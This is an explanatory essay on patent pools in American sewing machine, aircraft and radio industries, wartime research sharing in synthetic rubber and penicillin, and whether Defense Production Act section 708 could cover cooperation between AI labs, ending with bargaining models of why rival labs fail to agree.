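When rivals hold patents on different parts of the same product, none of them can sell it without risking a lawsuit from the others. Such rivals can license their patents together in a patent pool. American makers of sewing machines, aircraft and radio equipment made such agreements between 1856 and 1921. These settled disputes over existing inventions, but some pools also seem to have reduced research on new ones.

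### Complementary and substitute patents

Patents are complementary when a product needs all of them. Suppose a product needs two patents with different owners, and manufacturers will license 100 − P units if the two fees add up to P. When one owner raises its fee, sales fall and the other owner loses income too. Neither takes the other's loss into account, so both charge too much. Each charges 33.3, and together they earn 2,222. A pool would charge 50 for both patents and earn 2,500, and manufacturers would pay less.

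Substitute patents offer alternative ways to make the product, so a manufacturer needs only one of them. If demand is the same and licensing costs the owners nothing, the owners undercut each other until the fee is close to zero. A pool would again charge 50, but this time manufacturers would pay more than they would without the pool. In the table, the buyers' gain is the most they would have paid for the licences minus what they do pay.

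| | Total fee per unit | Units licensed | Owners' income | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary patents, separate owners | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 556 |
| Complementary patents, pool | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Substitute patents, separate owners | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Substitute patents, pool | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

Carl Shapiro applied the reasoning about complementary patents to modern industries in *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (2001). Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in *Efficient Patent Pools* (2004), noted that many patents fall somewhere between complements and substitutes. They showed that a pool is less likely to harm buyers if each owner stays free to license its own patents separately. If the patents are substitutes, one owner could then offer its patent for 49, the other would cut its price in response, and the pool's price would collapse. If they are complements,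 a licence to one is no use without a licence to the other, so separate licensing does not threaten the pool.

A pool gains more when there are more owners, but it is also harder to form. If the product needs four patents, each with a different owner, each owner charges 20 and earns 400. In a pool of all four, each could earn 625. But if only three pool, they earn 370 each, less than with no pool, while the fourth earns 1,111. The three therefore have no reason to pool without the fourth, and an owner who is slow to join can ask for more than an equal share.

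### Sewing machines

The American sewing machine industry had four such owners in the 1850s. Mossoff's *The Rise and Fall of the First American Patent Thicket* describes how they came to block each other. Elias Howe had an 1846 patent on a machine that combined a shuttle with a needle with its eye near the point. Together these made a lockstitch, which doesn't unravel easily. Howe couldn't find backers to manufacture the machine, and in 1852 he began suing the firms selling machines based on the same idea.

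Isaac Singer, whose 1850 machine clearly infringed Howe's patent, tried to have it overturned. He paid for the inventor Walter Hunt to rebuild a similar machine that Hunt had made in 1834 but never patented. The Patent Office ruled in May 1854 that Hunt had abandoned the invention by waiting so long. Singer settled that July, paying Howe $15,000 and agreeing to a royalty of $25 a machine. A Singer machine cost $125, at a time when the average American family earned less than $500 a year.

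The settlement made the litigation worse. Singer and Howe announced that every competing machine infringed their patents, and the other manufacturers had their own patents to enforce. Singer's company was soon defending more than 20 lawsuits while suing two of its main competitors, Grover & Baker and Wheeler & Wilson. The testimony in one case filled 3,575 pages. No firm could make a practical machine without using others' patents.

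In October 1856 most of the parties were in Albany, New York, for a trial. Orlando Potter, a lawyer who was also president of Grover & Baker, proposed that Howe and the three manufacturers combine their patents. Howe resisted at first, as the last owner to join would in the example with four patents, and got special terms:

- Each manufacturer paid the pool $15 for every machine it made.
- Howe received $5 of this for each machine sold in the United States and $1 for each one exported.
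- Part of the rest went into a fund for lawsuits, and the four members divided what remained.
- The pool had to license at least 24 manufacturers, which protected Howe's income.
- All four members had to consent to any new licence.

The members remained free to compete in selling machines. The pool, known as the Sewing Machine Combination, usually granted licences to other firms unless they wanted to copy a member's machine. In 1860 it cut the fee to $7 and Howe's share to $1. Singer had been paying Howe alone $25 before the pool, so the change fits the pricing example well. Sales grew enough to make up for Howe's lower rate, and his royalties had exceeded $2 million by the time the patent expired in 1867.

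Mossoff credits the pool with freeing manufacturers to build the industry. Wheeler & Wilson more than tripled its sales between 1856 and 1858, despite a recession, and Singer's rose from 883 machines in 1855 to 262,316 in 1876. But Singer's sales had already tripled between 1855 and 1856, before the pool could have had much effect. The company had begun letting customers pay by instalments, and it later gave them $50 for an old machine. The pool probably helped by ending the expense and uncertainty of the lawsuits, though the sales figures don't show how much of the growth came from the pool and how much from better marketing.

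The members used their common fund to sue outsiders who infringed their patents, and in February 1859 a court granted injunctions in 15 cases on one day. Newspapers attacked the Combination as a monopoly, and some people accused its members of fixing prices, although its rules did not require that. The Combination lasted until its last patent expired in 1877, when Singer was making more than half of the industry's sales.

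### Aircraft

Private owners set up the sewing machine pool without government help. The aircraft pool of 1917 formed under heavy government pressure, and historians still disagree about whether the industry needed it.

The Wright brothers' 1906 patent described a way to keep an aeroplane level by twisting its wings. It also claimed any other system that moved the outer edges of the two wings in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss, a rival manufacturer, used hinged flaps instead, which soon became standard. The Wrights sued in 1909 and won in 1914. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) reports that Curtiss then made a small change to the controls, which forced the Wright company to start a new case. In 1916 Curtiss received a patent on a flying boat with wing flaps, so both sides now had claims on the rest of the industry.

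By then Orville Wright had sold out, and the successor company, Wright-Martin, was demanding $1,000 for every aeroplane other firms built, which some of them paid. In January 1917, with the United States about to enter the First World War, the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement. In March a federal research body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, suggested a pool. Wright-Martin wanted a 5 percent royalty and the government offered 1.25 percent, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, a history of the period. The government had strong bargaining power because it could offer large orders and Congress had passed a law that would have let it take over the patents.

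The manufacturers founded the Manufacturers Aircraft Association on July 24, 1917, to run the pool. Members paid $200 for each aeroplane, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association. Wright-Martin and Curtiss could each collect no more than $2 million. After newspapers complained about an "aircraft trust", the members halved the fee. The pool soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a paper on the association's early years.

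Apart from these payments, members could use almost all of each other's patents free. Bittlingmayer explains why a firm might agree to this. Suppose a firm's patents are worth 100 to its rivals, and it can collect three-eighths of that in royalties. The rivals keep another three-eighths, and the remaining quarter is lost because the fees discourage some use. If every firm charges royalties this way, the firm earns 37.5 from its own patents and keeps three-eighths of the value of its rivals' patents. If they all share freely, it earns nothing from its own patents but gets the full value of its rivals'. It gains from sharing if its rivals' patents are worth more than 60 to it.

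Free sharing also avoids a lot of negotiation. The pool had nine members within a few months, and separate licences between each pair of members would have required 36 agreements. Wright-Martin, however, owned a basic patent that was probably worth much more to its rivals than their patents were to it, which would explain why it needed a large payment to join.

#### Was the industry really paralysed?

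In the standard account, the patent war held back American aviation until the government intervened. Some firms were reluctant to accept government contracts because they feared infringement suits, and American pilots went to war mostly in European aircraft. Katznelson and Howells (2015) reject this account in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*. They argue that patents did not stop anyone from making aircraft, and that officials invented the crisis to obtain the technology cheaply.

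Their strongest evidence is what manufacturers did. The Wrights won their case against Curtiss but never used it to shut down his factory, which became the country's leading producer. *Patent Wars Sidebar*, a summary of their findings, reports that production, investment and patenting were all rising before 1917. In a 2014 piece for Oxford University Press, they add that the pool cut the Wright royalty to 1 percent, while Congress considered 5 percent fair for a single patent belonging to an enemy. The government was the industry's main customer, so it had an interest in low royalties.

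Other writers also doubt that patents explain America's slow start. Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers, Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015) quotes the historian Tom Crouch, who accepts that the United States had fallen far behind Europe but finds "little solid evidence" that the lawsuits had a serious effect. *The Anti-Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016) attributes the delay to causes other than the law. However, Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015), a post on an advocacy blog, disputes one of Katznelson and Howells's main claims.

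Katznelson and Howells have the better case against the claim that patents paralysed the aircraft industry, since the industry was expanding. But it might have expanded faster without the lawsuits, and the $1,000 an aeroplane that Wright-Martin demanded was a real cost to the firms that paid it. The pool clearly made aircraft cheaper to build, but much of the saving came at the expense of the patent owners.

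#### New inventions under the pool

Members also had to share their future patents, which reduced the reward for inventing. Suppose an improvement costs 20 to develop and is worth 10 to each of nine members. In a royalty-free pool, the inventor would gain only 10 and would not develop it. If the inventor could collect three-eighths of the improvement's value to the other eight members, it would receive 30 in royalties, gain 40 in total and go ahead. Competitors in the pool could also use the improvement immediately, so the inventor would get no lead over them.

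The agreement partly dealt with this problem by letting a board of arbitrators award royalties for major advances, or for patents that had cost a lot to develop. Between 1929 and 1935 members brought 159 patents to the board, which awarded money for 51 and refused it for 87. The sums were small. Of the $4.36 million in royalties that members had paid by 1933, the Wright and Curtiss companies received $2 million each, and all the other patent owners together received $360,000, about 8 percent.

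In 1972 the Justice Department sued the association's members, arguing that the pool weakened competition in research. One official in its antitrust division described such an agreement as "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". The members ended the pool under a settlement in 1975.

Bittlingmayer doubts that the aircraft pool did much to slow research. It did not cover engines or instruments, and its members could still compete by designing better aircraft. Douglas's share of the aircraft in US passenger airlines' fleets rose from zero in 1932 to 93 percent in 1944, then fell to 27 percent in 1965. Such large changes suggest that manufacturers had not agreed to stop competing. Between 1968 and 1972 the pool's new patents made up only 8 percent of all new US aerospace patents.

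These figures are good evidence that the pool did not end competition in aircraft design, but weaker evidence about how much members would have invented without it. Hanlon and Jaworski (2019), in *Spillover Effects of Intellectual Property Protection in the Interwar Aircraft Industry*, explain that airframe designs had little legal protection until Congress strengthened it in 1926, so later progress may be partly due to that change.

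### Radio

The dispute in radio was over the vacuum tube, which detects and amplifies signals. The American Marconi company, which British Marconi controlled, owned John Ambrose Fleming's patent on a two-element tube. Lee de Forest had patented a better tube with a third element, the grid. In 1916 a federal court in New York held that De Forest's tube infringed Fleming's patent. Marconi conceded that it could not use the grid without infringing De Forest's patents. Neither side could lawfully make the three-element tube without the other's permission. The telephone company AT&T had bought rights to De Forest's patents, so it faced the same obstacle.

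The First World War suspended the radio patent dispute for a time. The Navy took over commercial radio stations in April 1917 and promised to protect its suppliers from infringement claims, so they could combine whichever inventions worked best. A 1918 law then required patent owners to seek compensation from the government instead of suing its contractors. These protections covered only government work, so the dispute returned when manufacturers began looking for private customers.

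Barnett argues that the lawsuits did not hold back innovation in radio between 1916 and 1918, and that the government later altered a solution that the market was already producing. The government's concerns also went beyond patents. In 1919 General Electric (GE) was negotiating to supply British Marconi with its powerful long-distance transmitters. Navy officers objected because they did not want a British company to control America's overseas radio links. GE instead founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) that October, and RCA took over American Marconi's business and patents.

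RCA still lacked the rights to the three-element tube. In January 1920 the Navy urged GE and AT&T to reach an agreement so that the public could buy tubes, and they licensed each other's patents that July. Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company, which used radio to run its shipping business, joined in 1921. The agreements eventually covered roughly 2,000 patents.

They also divided the business. AT&T kept telephone service and much of the market for radio transmitters, while GE and its partners took radio telegraphy and home receivers. RCA would sell the receivers but not make them, buying 60 percent from GE and 40 percent from Westinghouse. The sewing machine manufacturers, by contrast, had shared their patents but still competed for the same customers.

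The agreements settled the dispute over the tube, but the companies signed them when broadcasting barely existed and did not foresee how popular it would become. AT&T and the RCA group were soon arguing over which of them the agreements allowed to run stations for profit and sell receivers to the public. An arbitrator largely sided with RCA in 1924, and two years later AT&T sold its broadcasting business to RCA.

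The Justice Department sued in 1930, alleging that the companies had illegally restrained competition. In a consent decree of November 1932, GE and Westinghouse agreed to give up their shares in RCA, and the companies' exclusive licences became non-exclusive. The decree made it possible for GE and Westinghouse to compete with RCA but left most of the patent pooling in place, and RCA could still license the combined patents to other manufacturers as a package.

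The Fleming patent expired in 1922, and in 1943 the US Supreme Court held that it had been invalid. Marconi's side of the original deadlock had therefore depended on a patent it should never have been able to enforce. Companies that pool their patents, like those that settle drug patent disputes, lose much of their reason to find out whether the patents are valid.

### What happened to later invention

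Pools could encourage research, because a firm that no longer fears a lawsuit can expect to earn more from a new product, but they could also discourage it if members have to share what they invent. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2010) found that the sewing machine pool appears to have reduced patenting and innovation, especially by its own members, which gives some support to the second view.

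Patent counts alone would leave some doubt about this, because the members may simply have needed fewer patents to bargain with, like the chip makers that licensed each other. Lampe and Moser therefore looked at sewing machines' stitches per minute as well, and found the same pattern. A single industry is still limited evidence, because progress may slow for other reasons as a technology matures.

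Lampe and Moser (2011), in *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation*, suggest that the pool also shifted research away from the technology it covered. New firms turned to inferior substitutes, even though the pool had lowered licence fees for the main technology. Members still paid lower fees than outsiders and faced less risk of a lawsuit, so outsiders had reason to avoid competing with them directly.

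#### Twenty industries in the 1930s

Lampe and Moser (2016), in *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, tested the effect more widely by studying 20 pools that American firms formed between 1930 and 1938, in products as varied as film, screws and furniture covers. The government enforced antitrust law only weakly for most of that period because it hoped cooperation would help the economy recover from the Depression.

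In the 2013 draft of their article, Lampe and Moser sorted 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948 by the Patent Office's narrow technical categories. They compared 433 categories that contained a pool's patents with 828 related categories that did not. Patenting had followed similar trends in both groups before the pools formed. Afterwards, each additional pool patent in a category reduced patent applications there by about 14 percent.

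The fall grew from an average of 9 percent in the first five years to 17 percent after that. The overall fall was slightly smaller, at 11 percent, when Lampe and Moser gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. Firms may therefore have dropped some unimportant patents, but that explains only a small part of the decline. A different statistical method, designed for count data, put the fall at 9 percent.

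Outsiders filed about 97 percent of the applications, and leaving out the pool members' patents hardly changed the result. The pools must therefore have affected outsiders. Some pools sued them aggressively. Two makers of furniture covers filed their first lawsuit nine days after forming a pool and had sued four competitors by 1941. A small firm that might have risked a dispute with one patent owner now faced several owners who shared a legal strategy.

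Patenting fell mainly in technologies where the pool members had been rivals. Applications fell by 56 percent in the 38 categories where a pool combined patents from more than one member, but did not clearly change in categories where one firm supplied all the pool's patents. If lower licence fees and fewer lawsuits had been the main influence, patenting should have increased in both groups. The difference suggests that the loss of competition mattered more.

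These results probably exaggerate the effect of pools in general. Most of the information about which patents each pool held came from antitrust cases, so the study over-represents pools that the government had reason to challenge. Sixteen of the 20 pools required members to contribute related patents they obtained later, and several divided up markets. Evidence on modern pools is mixed. Lampe and Moser cite studies that found more innovation after a pool for compact discs and less after pools for optical disc drives. Antitrust authorities now look more carefully at what a pool contains.

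#### Technicolor and Kodak

The colour film pool offers more direct evidence about research. In the early 1930s Technicolor dominated high-quality colour film with a bulky camera that ran three strips of film at once. Technicolor and Eastman Kodak were separately trying to develop a single-strip film that would work in ordinary cameras. Such film would have made colour films much cheaper, but it threatened Technicolor's existing business.

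Kodak and Technicolor pooled their patents in June 1934, and their work on single-strip film slowed. The agreement also barred Kodak until 1945 from commercially processing single-strip film of the width that professional studios used. Technicolor introduced its own version in 1941, but the picture was too grainy for studio work and did not threaten the three-strip system.

The Justice Department sued in 1947. Kodak spent $15 million improving colour film between 1921 and 1948, an average of about half a million dollars a year, but it spent more than $3 million in 1948 alone. Consent decrees in 1948 and 1950 opened the companies' patents to others, and Kodak introduced a successful single-strip film in 1950. The share of American films made in colour rose from 20 percent that year to 58 percent in 1954.

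Television may also have encouraged studios to switch, since its pictures were mostly black and white. Postwar inflation also explains some of the rise in Kodak's spending. But the agreement probably delayed the technology, given the timing of that spending and the promise not to process the new film.

### Ending a lawsuit and ending research

Technicolor and Kodak could have ended any patent dispute by licensing their existing patents to each other, without the promise about processing. The promise protected Technicolor's old product from a new one, much as an incumbent protects its own product by buying a rival's project and closing it.

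The terms for future inventions therefore matter most. If members share only the patents they already own, each can still profit from its next invention by keeping it to itself or charging others to use it. If they must also share later patents without charge, as most aircraft manufacturers had to, they have less reason to do research. Similarly, in the cost-cutting example, when two firms shared results but set separate budgets, each halved its research. Members may still benefit from each other's work, and the aircraft industry continued to advance under such terms.

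Dividing up markets reduces the incentive further, because a firm gains little from inventing a product it has agreed not to sell. Neither arrangement requires anyone to close a laboratory, so a pool is an unreliable way to stop an innovation race. The sewing machine manufacturers had settled their lawsuits against each other by the end of 1856, but any of them could still try to build a better machine.

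## Governments that pooled rival research in wartime

The pools that American aircraft and radio companies formed around the First World War mainly combined patents. Under US government programmes in the Second World War, companies competing in synthetic rubber and penicillin shared technical knowledge as well as patents. The government also helped pay for factories and took most of the output. Both products went from almost nothing to mass production in about three years. But the sharing, the government money and the guaranteed market came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from sharing.

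### What a government can add

Rivals can agree to share research, but they cannot supply their own customer. In the race model, two labs that share results and coordinate their budgets take 1.25 years on average to make the discovery, compared with 0.72 years if they race. A government in a hurry can offset this by promising to buy the product, which raises the prize, W. Each lab's success rate, h, then satisfies

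h² + rh = 2rW

At a discount rate (r) of 0.1, the two labs match their racing speed (h = 0.696) if the prize is about 2.8 times as large.

A company that builds a factory in wartime may lose its market when peace returns. The government can take on that risk by paying for the factory, or reduce it by letting the company quickly deduct the cost from its taxable income. It can also settle patent terms at the start and protect companies from antitrust suits over the information they share.

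The power to compel companies to cooperate can help a government even if it never uses that power. Elias Howe got special terms in the sewing machine pool because the other manufacturers needed his patent. But in wartime, an owner who holds out risks the government taking the patent, as Congress prepared to do with aircraft patents in 1917. Officials can also direct scarce steel to the companies that cooperate.

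### Synthetic rubber

Before the war the United States imported nearly all its rubber, mostly from Southeast Asia. The German company IG Farben had developed Buna S, a synthetic tyre rubber made from the chemicals butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey controlled the US patents through a partnership with IG Farben. The tyre maker Goodrich had its own synthetic rubber, and Standard sued the company for infringement in 1941.

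The U.S. government set up the Rubber Reserve Company in 1940 to stockpile natural rubber, and later put it in charge of synthetic production. On December 19, 1941, twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Standard Oil, Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber agreed to pool their patents through Rubber Reserve and exchange technical information. According to the Polymer Science Learning Center, an educational website, this was the first time so many American companies had agreed to share trade secrets.

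The companies acted partly under government pressure. In 1942 Time magazine reported that patents no longer held up the programme, and gave much of the credit to "nudges from the Department of Justice". The department was investigating Standard's dealings with IG Farben, and in March 1942 Standard settled the case by agreeing to license its rubber patents without royalties for the rest of the war.

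That same month, industry and government agreed on a single formula for the rubber. The four tyre companies then designed, built and ran government-owned plants that all used it, so engineers at one plant could apply what those at another had learned. Further agreements in 1942 extended the exchange to oil and chemical companies that made butadiene and styrene. A joint research programme also brought in 11 university groups.

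Building the plants was harder than agreeing on the formula. President Roosevelt appointed the Rubber Survey Committee in August 1942 to settle disputes over how to proceed. It recommended more plants, including one to make 27,000 tons of butadiene from grain. It also warned that the programme could succeed on time only if its builders were guaranteed priority for materials.

### Penicillin

Howard Florey's team at Oxford had shown that penicillin could cure infections, but Britain's chemical industry was too busy with war work to make it in quantity. NDHI's *Medical Innovation* reports that Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley travelled to the United States in the summer of 1941 to look for help, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. They persuaded the drug companies Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to join the effort, according to the National WWII Museum (2017). They also went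 to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialised in fermentation.

The existing method grew the mould on the surface of a liquid, which took thousands of flasks or milk bottles a day. Peoria's researchers grew it inside the liquid instead, so producers could use tanks holding thousands of litres, as MIT Technology Review describes. They also tested moulds from around the world and found the best one on a cantaloupe from a Peoria market. *Penicillin*, published by the laboratory's parent agency, the Agricultural Research Service, credits the laboratory with working out mass production. The drug companies did much of the engineering, but Peoria's results came from a public laboratory, so no company had to reveal its own secrets to get them.

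The companies were more guarded with each other. In late 1941 they agreed with a government medical research committee to work independently and report their progress to it. The committee could share a company's findings only with that company's permission. Merck and Squibb began exchanging research and production information in February 1942, and Pfizer joined them that September, but other producers did not join.

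A law passed in June 1942 allowed the chairman of the War Production Board, after consulting the Attorney General, to certify that a joint activity was necessary for the war. Companies could then take part without risking an antitrust case. Officials used this procedure in late 1943 for a separate project, in which companies exchanged findings on making penicillin chemically, without mould. *Production of Penicillin*, a letter to a medical journal, describes a partnership that set aside "commercialism, patents, and antitrust law". This description seems too generous, since companies producing penicillin by fermentation still kept some of their methods secret.

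The War Production Board eventually chose about 20 companies to make penicillin and gave them priority for equipment. The government paid about $8 million for six plants, and companies spent roughly three times as much on 16 plants of their own, many of which qualified for quick tax write-offs. The armed forces took most of the output. Pfizer opened the first large plant with deep tanks in March 1944.

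### Wartime research contracts

The committee that dealt with the penicillin companies belonged to the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most of America's wartime research outside the armed forces' own laboratories. OSRD placed more than 2,200 contracts, worth over half a billion dollars, with companies and universities. It paid contractors' costs and overheads but no profit, so companies had to look elsewhere for a commercial reward.

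The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) used two versions of the patent clause in its research contracts. Most contracts had the "long form", which let the contractor own what it invented and gave the government a free licence for military purposes. Under the "short form", OSRD decided who would own the invention. It used the short form mainly for medical and atomic research, where private control was harder to defend.

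The long form let the government use an invention at once and have any manufacturer make it for the war. The inventor could still charge for civilian use after the war, and so had more to gain from a new invention than most members of the aircraft pool did.

The contracts changed where Americans invented things. Using data on all OSRD-funded inventions, Gross and Sampat (2023) found in *America, Jump-Started* that the programme created technology clusters across the country, along with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, and seem to have continued because inventors and companies benefit from being near others in the same field. The programme also shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies OSRD had funded.

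This is strong evidence that wartime spending had lasting benefits, but it does not test cooperation between rivals. The places with the most contracts received more money, and OSRD placed contracts where good researchers already worked. Gross and Sampat caution in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* against applying lessons from the war too freely to other settings.

### Did sharing cause the speed?

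| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber (thousand tons) | 8 | 22 | 230 | 760 | 820 |
| Penicillin (billion units) | Almost none | Almost none | 21 | 1,663 | 6,800 |

The growth alone does not show what caused it. In the race model, a purchase guarantee that doubles the prize speeds up two racing labs exactly as much as shared results that halve their costs. Either one cuts the expected wait from 0.72 to 0.37 years, and the two together cut it to 0.19.

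The timing of the rubber programme suggests that a lack of factories held back output. The companies had pooled their patents by the end of 1941 and agreed on a formula by March 1942, but they made only 22,000 tons that year. Time magazine reported in 1942 that the government planned for 400,000 tons by the middle of 1943 but had signed contracts for less than half of that. Output grew tenfold in 1943 as the new plants opened.

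The delay was damaging. Japan had cut off almost all supplies of natural rubber by April 1942, and Field (2023), in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, argues that the shortage reduced both manufacturing productivity and military capability. Many people had foreseen the danger. Government funding for large plants in 1940 would probably have gained more time than the sharing agreement did.

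During the war, roughly a thousand chemists in American and British laboratories searched for a chemical method of making penicillin, sharing their results under government supervision. They found no practical method before the war ended, while fermentation succeeded with more limited sharing between companies. This shows that sharing and public money could not guarantee a fast result. It doesn't prove that sharing was useless, because the chemical problem was probably much harder.

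Sharing seems to have helped most with knowledge that somebody already had. Without sharing, Standard could have tied up the tyre companies in court, and four companies using different formulas would have had less to learn from one another. Peoria's mould and growing method likewise saved each drug company from finding its own. The war also gave researchers a reason to cooperate that would be hard to replace with money.

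### After the war

The government sold most of its rubber plants to private companies in 1955, and the joint research programme ended the following year. Companies had generally kept the patents on their own inventions, but the government and the other participants had the right to use them. The penicillin researchers at Peoria patented their production methods and assigned the patents to the Department of Agriculture, which let American companies use them freely. The drug companies kept their own process patents. The government sold its penicillin plants too.

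Peacetime rubber research gives a better idea than wartime research of how sharing affects invention, since the emergency had passed. In *Synthetic Rubber* (1958), a study for the Senate Subcommittee on Patents, Trademarks, and Copyrights, the economist Robert Solo argued that the shared research had produced little that was fundamentally new. Morris (2017), a history of the research programme from 1942 to 1956, concludes that it ultimately failed. On this account, government programmes are good at improving existing products but rarely create new ones, which vigorous competition does better.

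One later invention supports the criticism. In the mid-1950s Goodrich and Firestone, each through its own research, found ways to make a synthetic material almost identical to natural rubber. Like some members of the Japanese consortia, they may have kept their best ideas out of the joint programme. But the timing also reflects European chemists' recent discovery of new catalysts, so the companies might not have succeeded earlier under any arrangement.

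Solo and Morris's criticism of the wartime effort is less persuasive, because the effort aimed to make a known rubber quickly. Their conclusion also does not hold everywhere. Branstetter and Sakakibara found that Japanese consortia did best on basic research, although those consortia often avoided including direct competitors.

### Voluntary agreements today

The nearest equivalent in current US law is section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets companies cooperate for national defence under government supervision, with a defence against antitrust claims. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

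1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, and can then delegate the work to a senior official.
2. The official consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
3. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the official chairs. The government normally gives seven days' public notice and keeps a full transcript.
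4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition, and no approach without one, could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

An agreement lasts five years, and officials can renew it. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry it out, and the participants must be reasonably representative of their industry. Either the official in charge or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement at any time after consulting the other and the FTC.

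Companies that follow the agreement may still have to go to court, but they can use it as a defence in civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The company has to prove that it kept to the agreement and the rules, and that the government authorised and actively supervised the arrangement. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. It also does not cover anything the company does after officials end the agreement.

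#### Recent uses

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Department of Energy published a draft agreement in November 2025 for a consortium covering the nuclear fuel supply chain, from mining to reprocessing.

In June 2026 the president found that limited capacity and fragile supply chains threatened munitions production, and gave the Secretary of War authority to make voluntary agreements (Federal Register, 2026). Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said such agreements would let companies "essentially collude" on supply problems (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). The nuclear and munitions agreements are meant to increase production, as the wartime programmes did.

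#### Is the Act in force?

Most of the Act's powers are temporary, and Congress renews them periodically. They include the powers to put government orders ahead of other customers' and to finance new production. A stopgap law moved their expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The president signed it on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). A separate bill would extend the powers for five years and change how the Act works (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

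Section 708 does not depend on these renewals, because the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts it from the expiry date. If the other powers lapsed, officials could still approve an agreement between rivals, but they could no longer use the Act to back it with money and priority orders. In the rubber programme, money and priority orders seem to have mattered at least as much as sharing.

#### Could it cover AI?

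The government has threatened to use the Act against an AI company, but under a different power from Section 708, which only protects companies that choose to cooperate. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that he could compel it to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

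Most proposals to protect cooperation between AI companies have taken other approaches. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests widening the law on research joint ventures and creating an exemption for sharing safety information, modelled on one for sharing information about cyber threats. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 proposed a separate AI-related exemption that would exclude companies the Attorney General or the FTC found to be acting in bad faith.

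Section 708 could plausibly cover joint work on securing AI systems against foreign theft, since the link to national defence is clear. An agreement to pause development would be harder to justify. The president would have to find that conditions in AI may directly threaten national defence, and the Attorney General would have to accept that nothing less restrictive would work. The section's heading refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply", and a pause would do the opposite. Its text does not expressly rule out limits on output, so a determined administration might try to use it for a pause. But the legal defence would apply only in American courts, and rivals abroad could continue development.

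## Why rivals fail to agree

In wartime a government can press rivals to cooperate. Otherwise they have to reach agreement themselves, and many race to the end even when a deal would leave both better off. Sometimes each is too sure of winning. In other cases they can't verify each other's claims, doubt that a promise will last, or want something they can't split by paying each other.

### When both sides expect to win

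Suppose labs A and B compete for a prize worth V, and finishing the race would cost them c_A and c_B. A puts its own chance of winning at p_A, so it expects p_A × V − c_A from racing and will refuse any deal that gives it less. B likewise wants at least p_B × V − c_B. They have only V to share, so no split satisfies both when

p_A + p_B − 1 > (c_A + c_B) / V

The left side measures the labs' combined overconfidence, since their true chances cannot add up to more than one. The right side is the cost they would save by stopping, as a share of the prize.

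If two labs are racing for a prize of 100, and each would spend 15 to continue, a lab that expects a 60 percent chance of winning wants at least 45 to settle. If both expect 60 percent, that leaves 10 to divide. If both expect 70 percent, each wants at least 55, and together they want 10 more than the prize. Whether they can settle depends only on the sum of their expected chances, so a leader that expects 80 percent can still settle with a laggard that expects 40.

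A larger prize makes agreement harder unless costs grow with it. If the prize were 1,000 and the costs were still 15 each, two labs that each expected a 52 percent chance of winning could not settle.

The formula assumes that a deal preserves the whole prize. In the first section's race, however, a deal delays the invention, which leaves less room for overconfidence. If both labs keep their racing speeds, they can agree on joint control only if each puts its own chance of winning below about 57 percent. If the deal closes one lab, the limit is about 52 percent.

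Rivals can wait for evidence about who is ahead, but they keep spending while they wait, so settling saves them less. Once each lab has spent 10 of its 15, settling saves the two labs only 10 in total, and they cannot agree if each puts its own chance of winning above 55 percent.

Another remedy is to tie part of the payment to later success, as Sanofi did when it offered Maze up to $600 million more if the drug did well. A confident seller can then accept less at the start. This works only if the buyer continues the project, because otherwise neither side learns who was right about its prospects.

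### Private information

Two labs may also disagree because each knows things about its own research that the other does not. Asking each other may not settle the matter, because a lab that wants to sell has a reason to exaggerate its progress, and a buyer has a reason to understate what the purchase is worth to it. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that if the two sides cannot be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee a deal whenever one is worthwhile without an outside subsidy.

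Suppose a lab is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner and between 0 and 100 to a rival. Every value is equally likely, and each side knows only its own. A sale is worthwhile whenever the lab is worth more to the rival, but even under the best possible procedure, the rival buys only when its value is at least 25 higher. About 44 percent of worthwhile deals therefore fail. These are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 84 percent of the possible gain.

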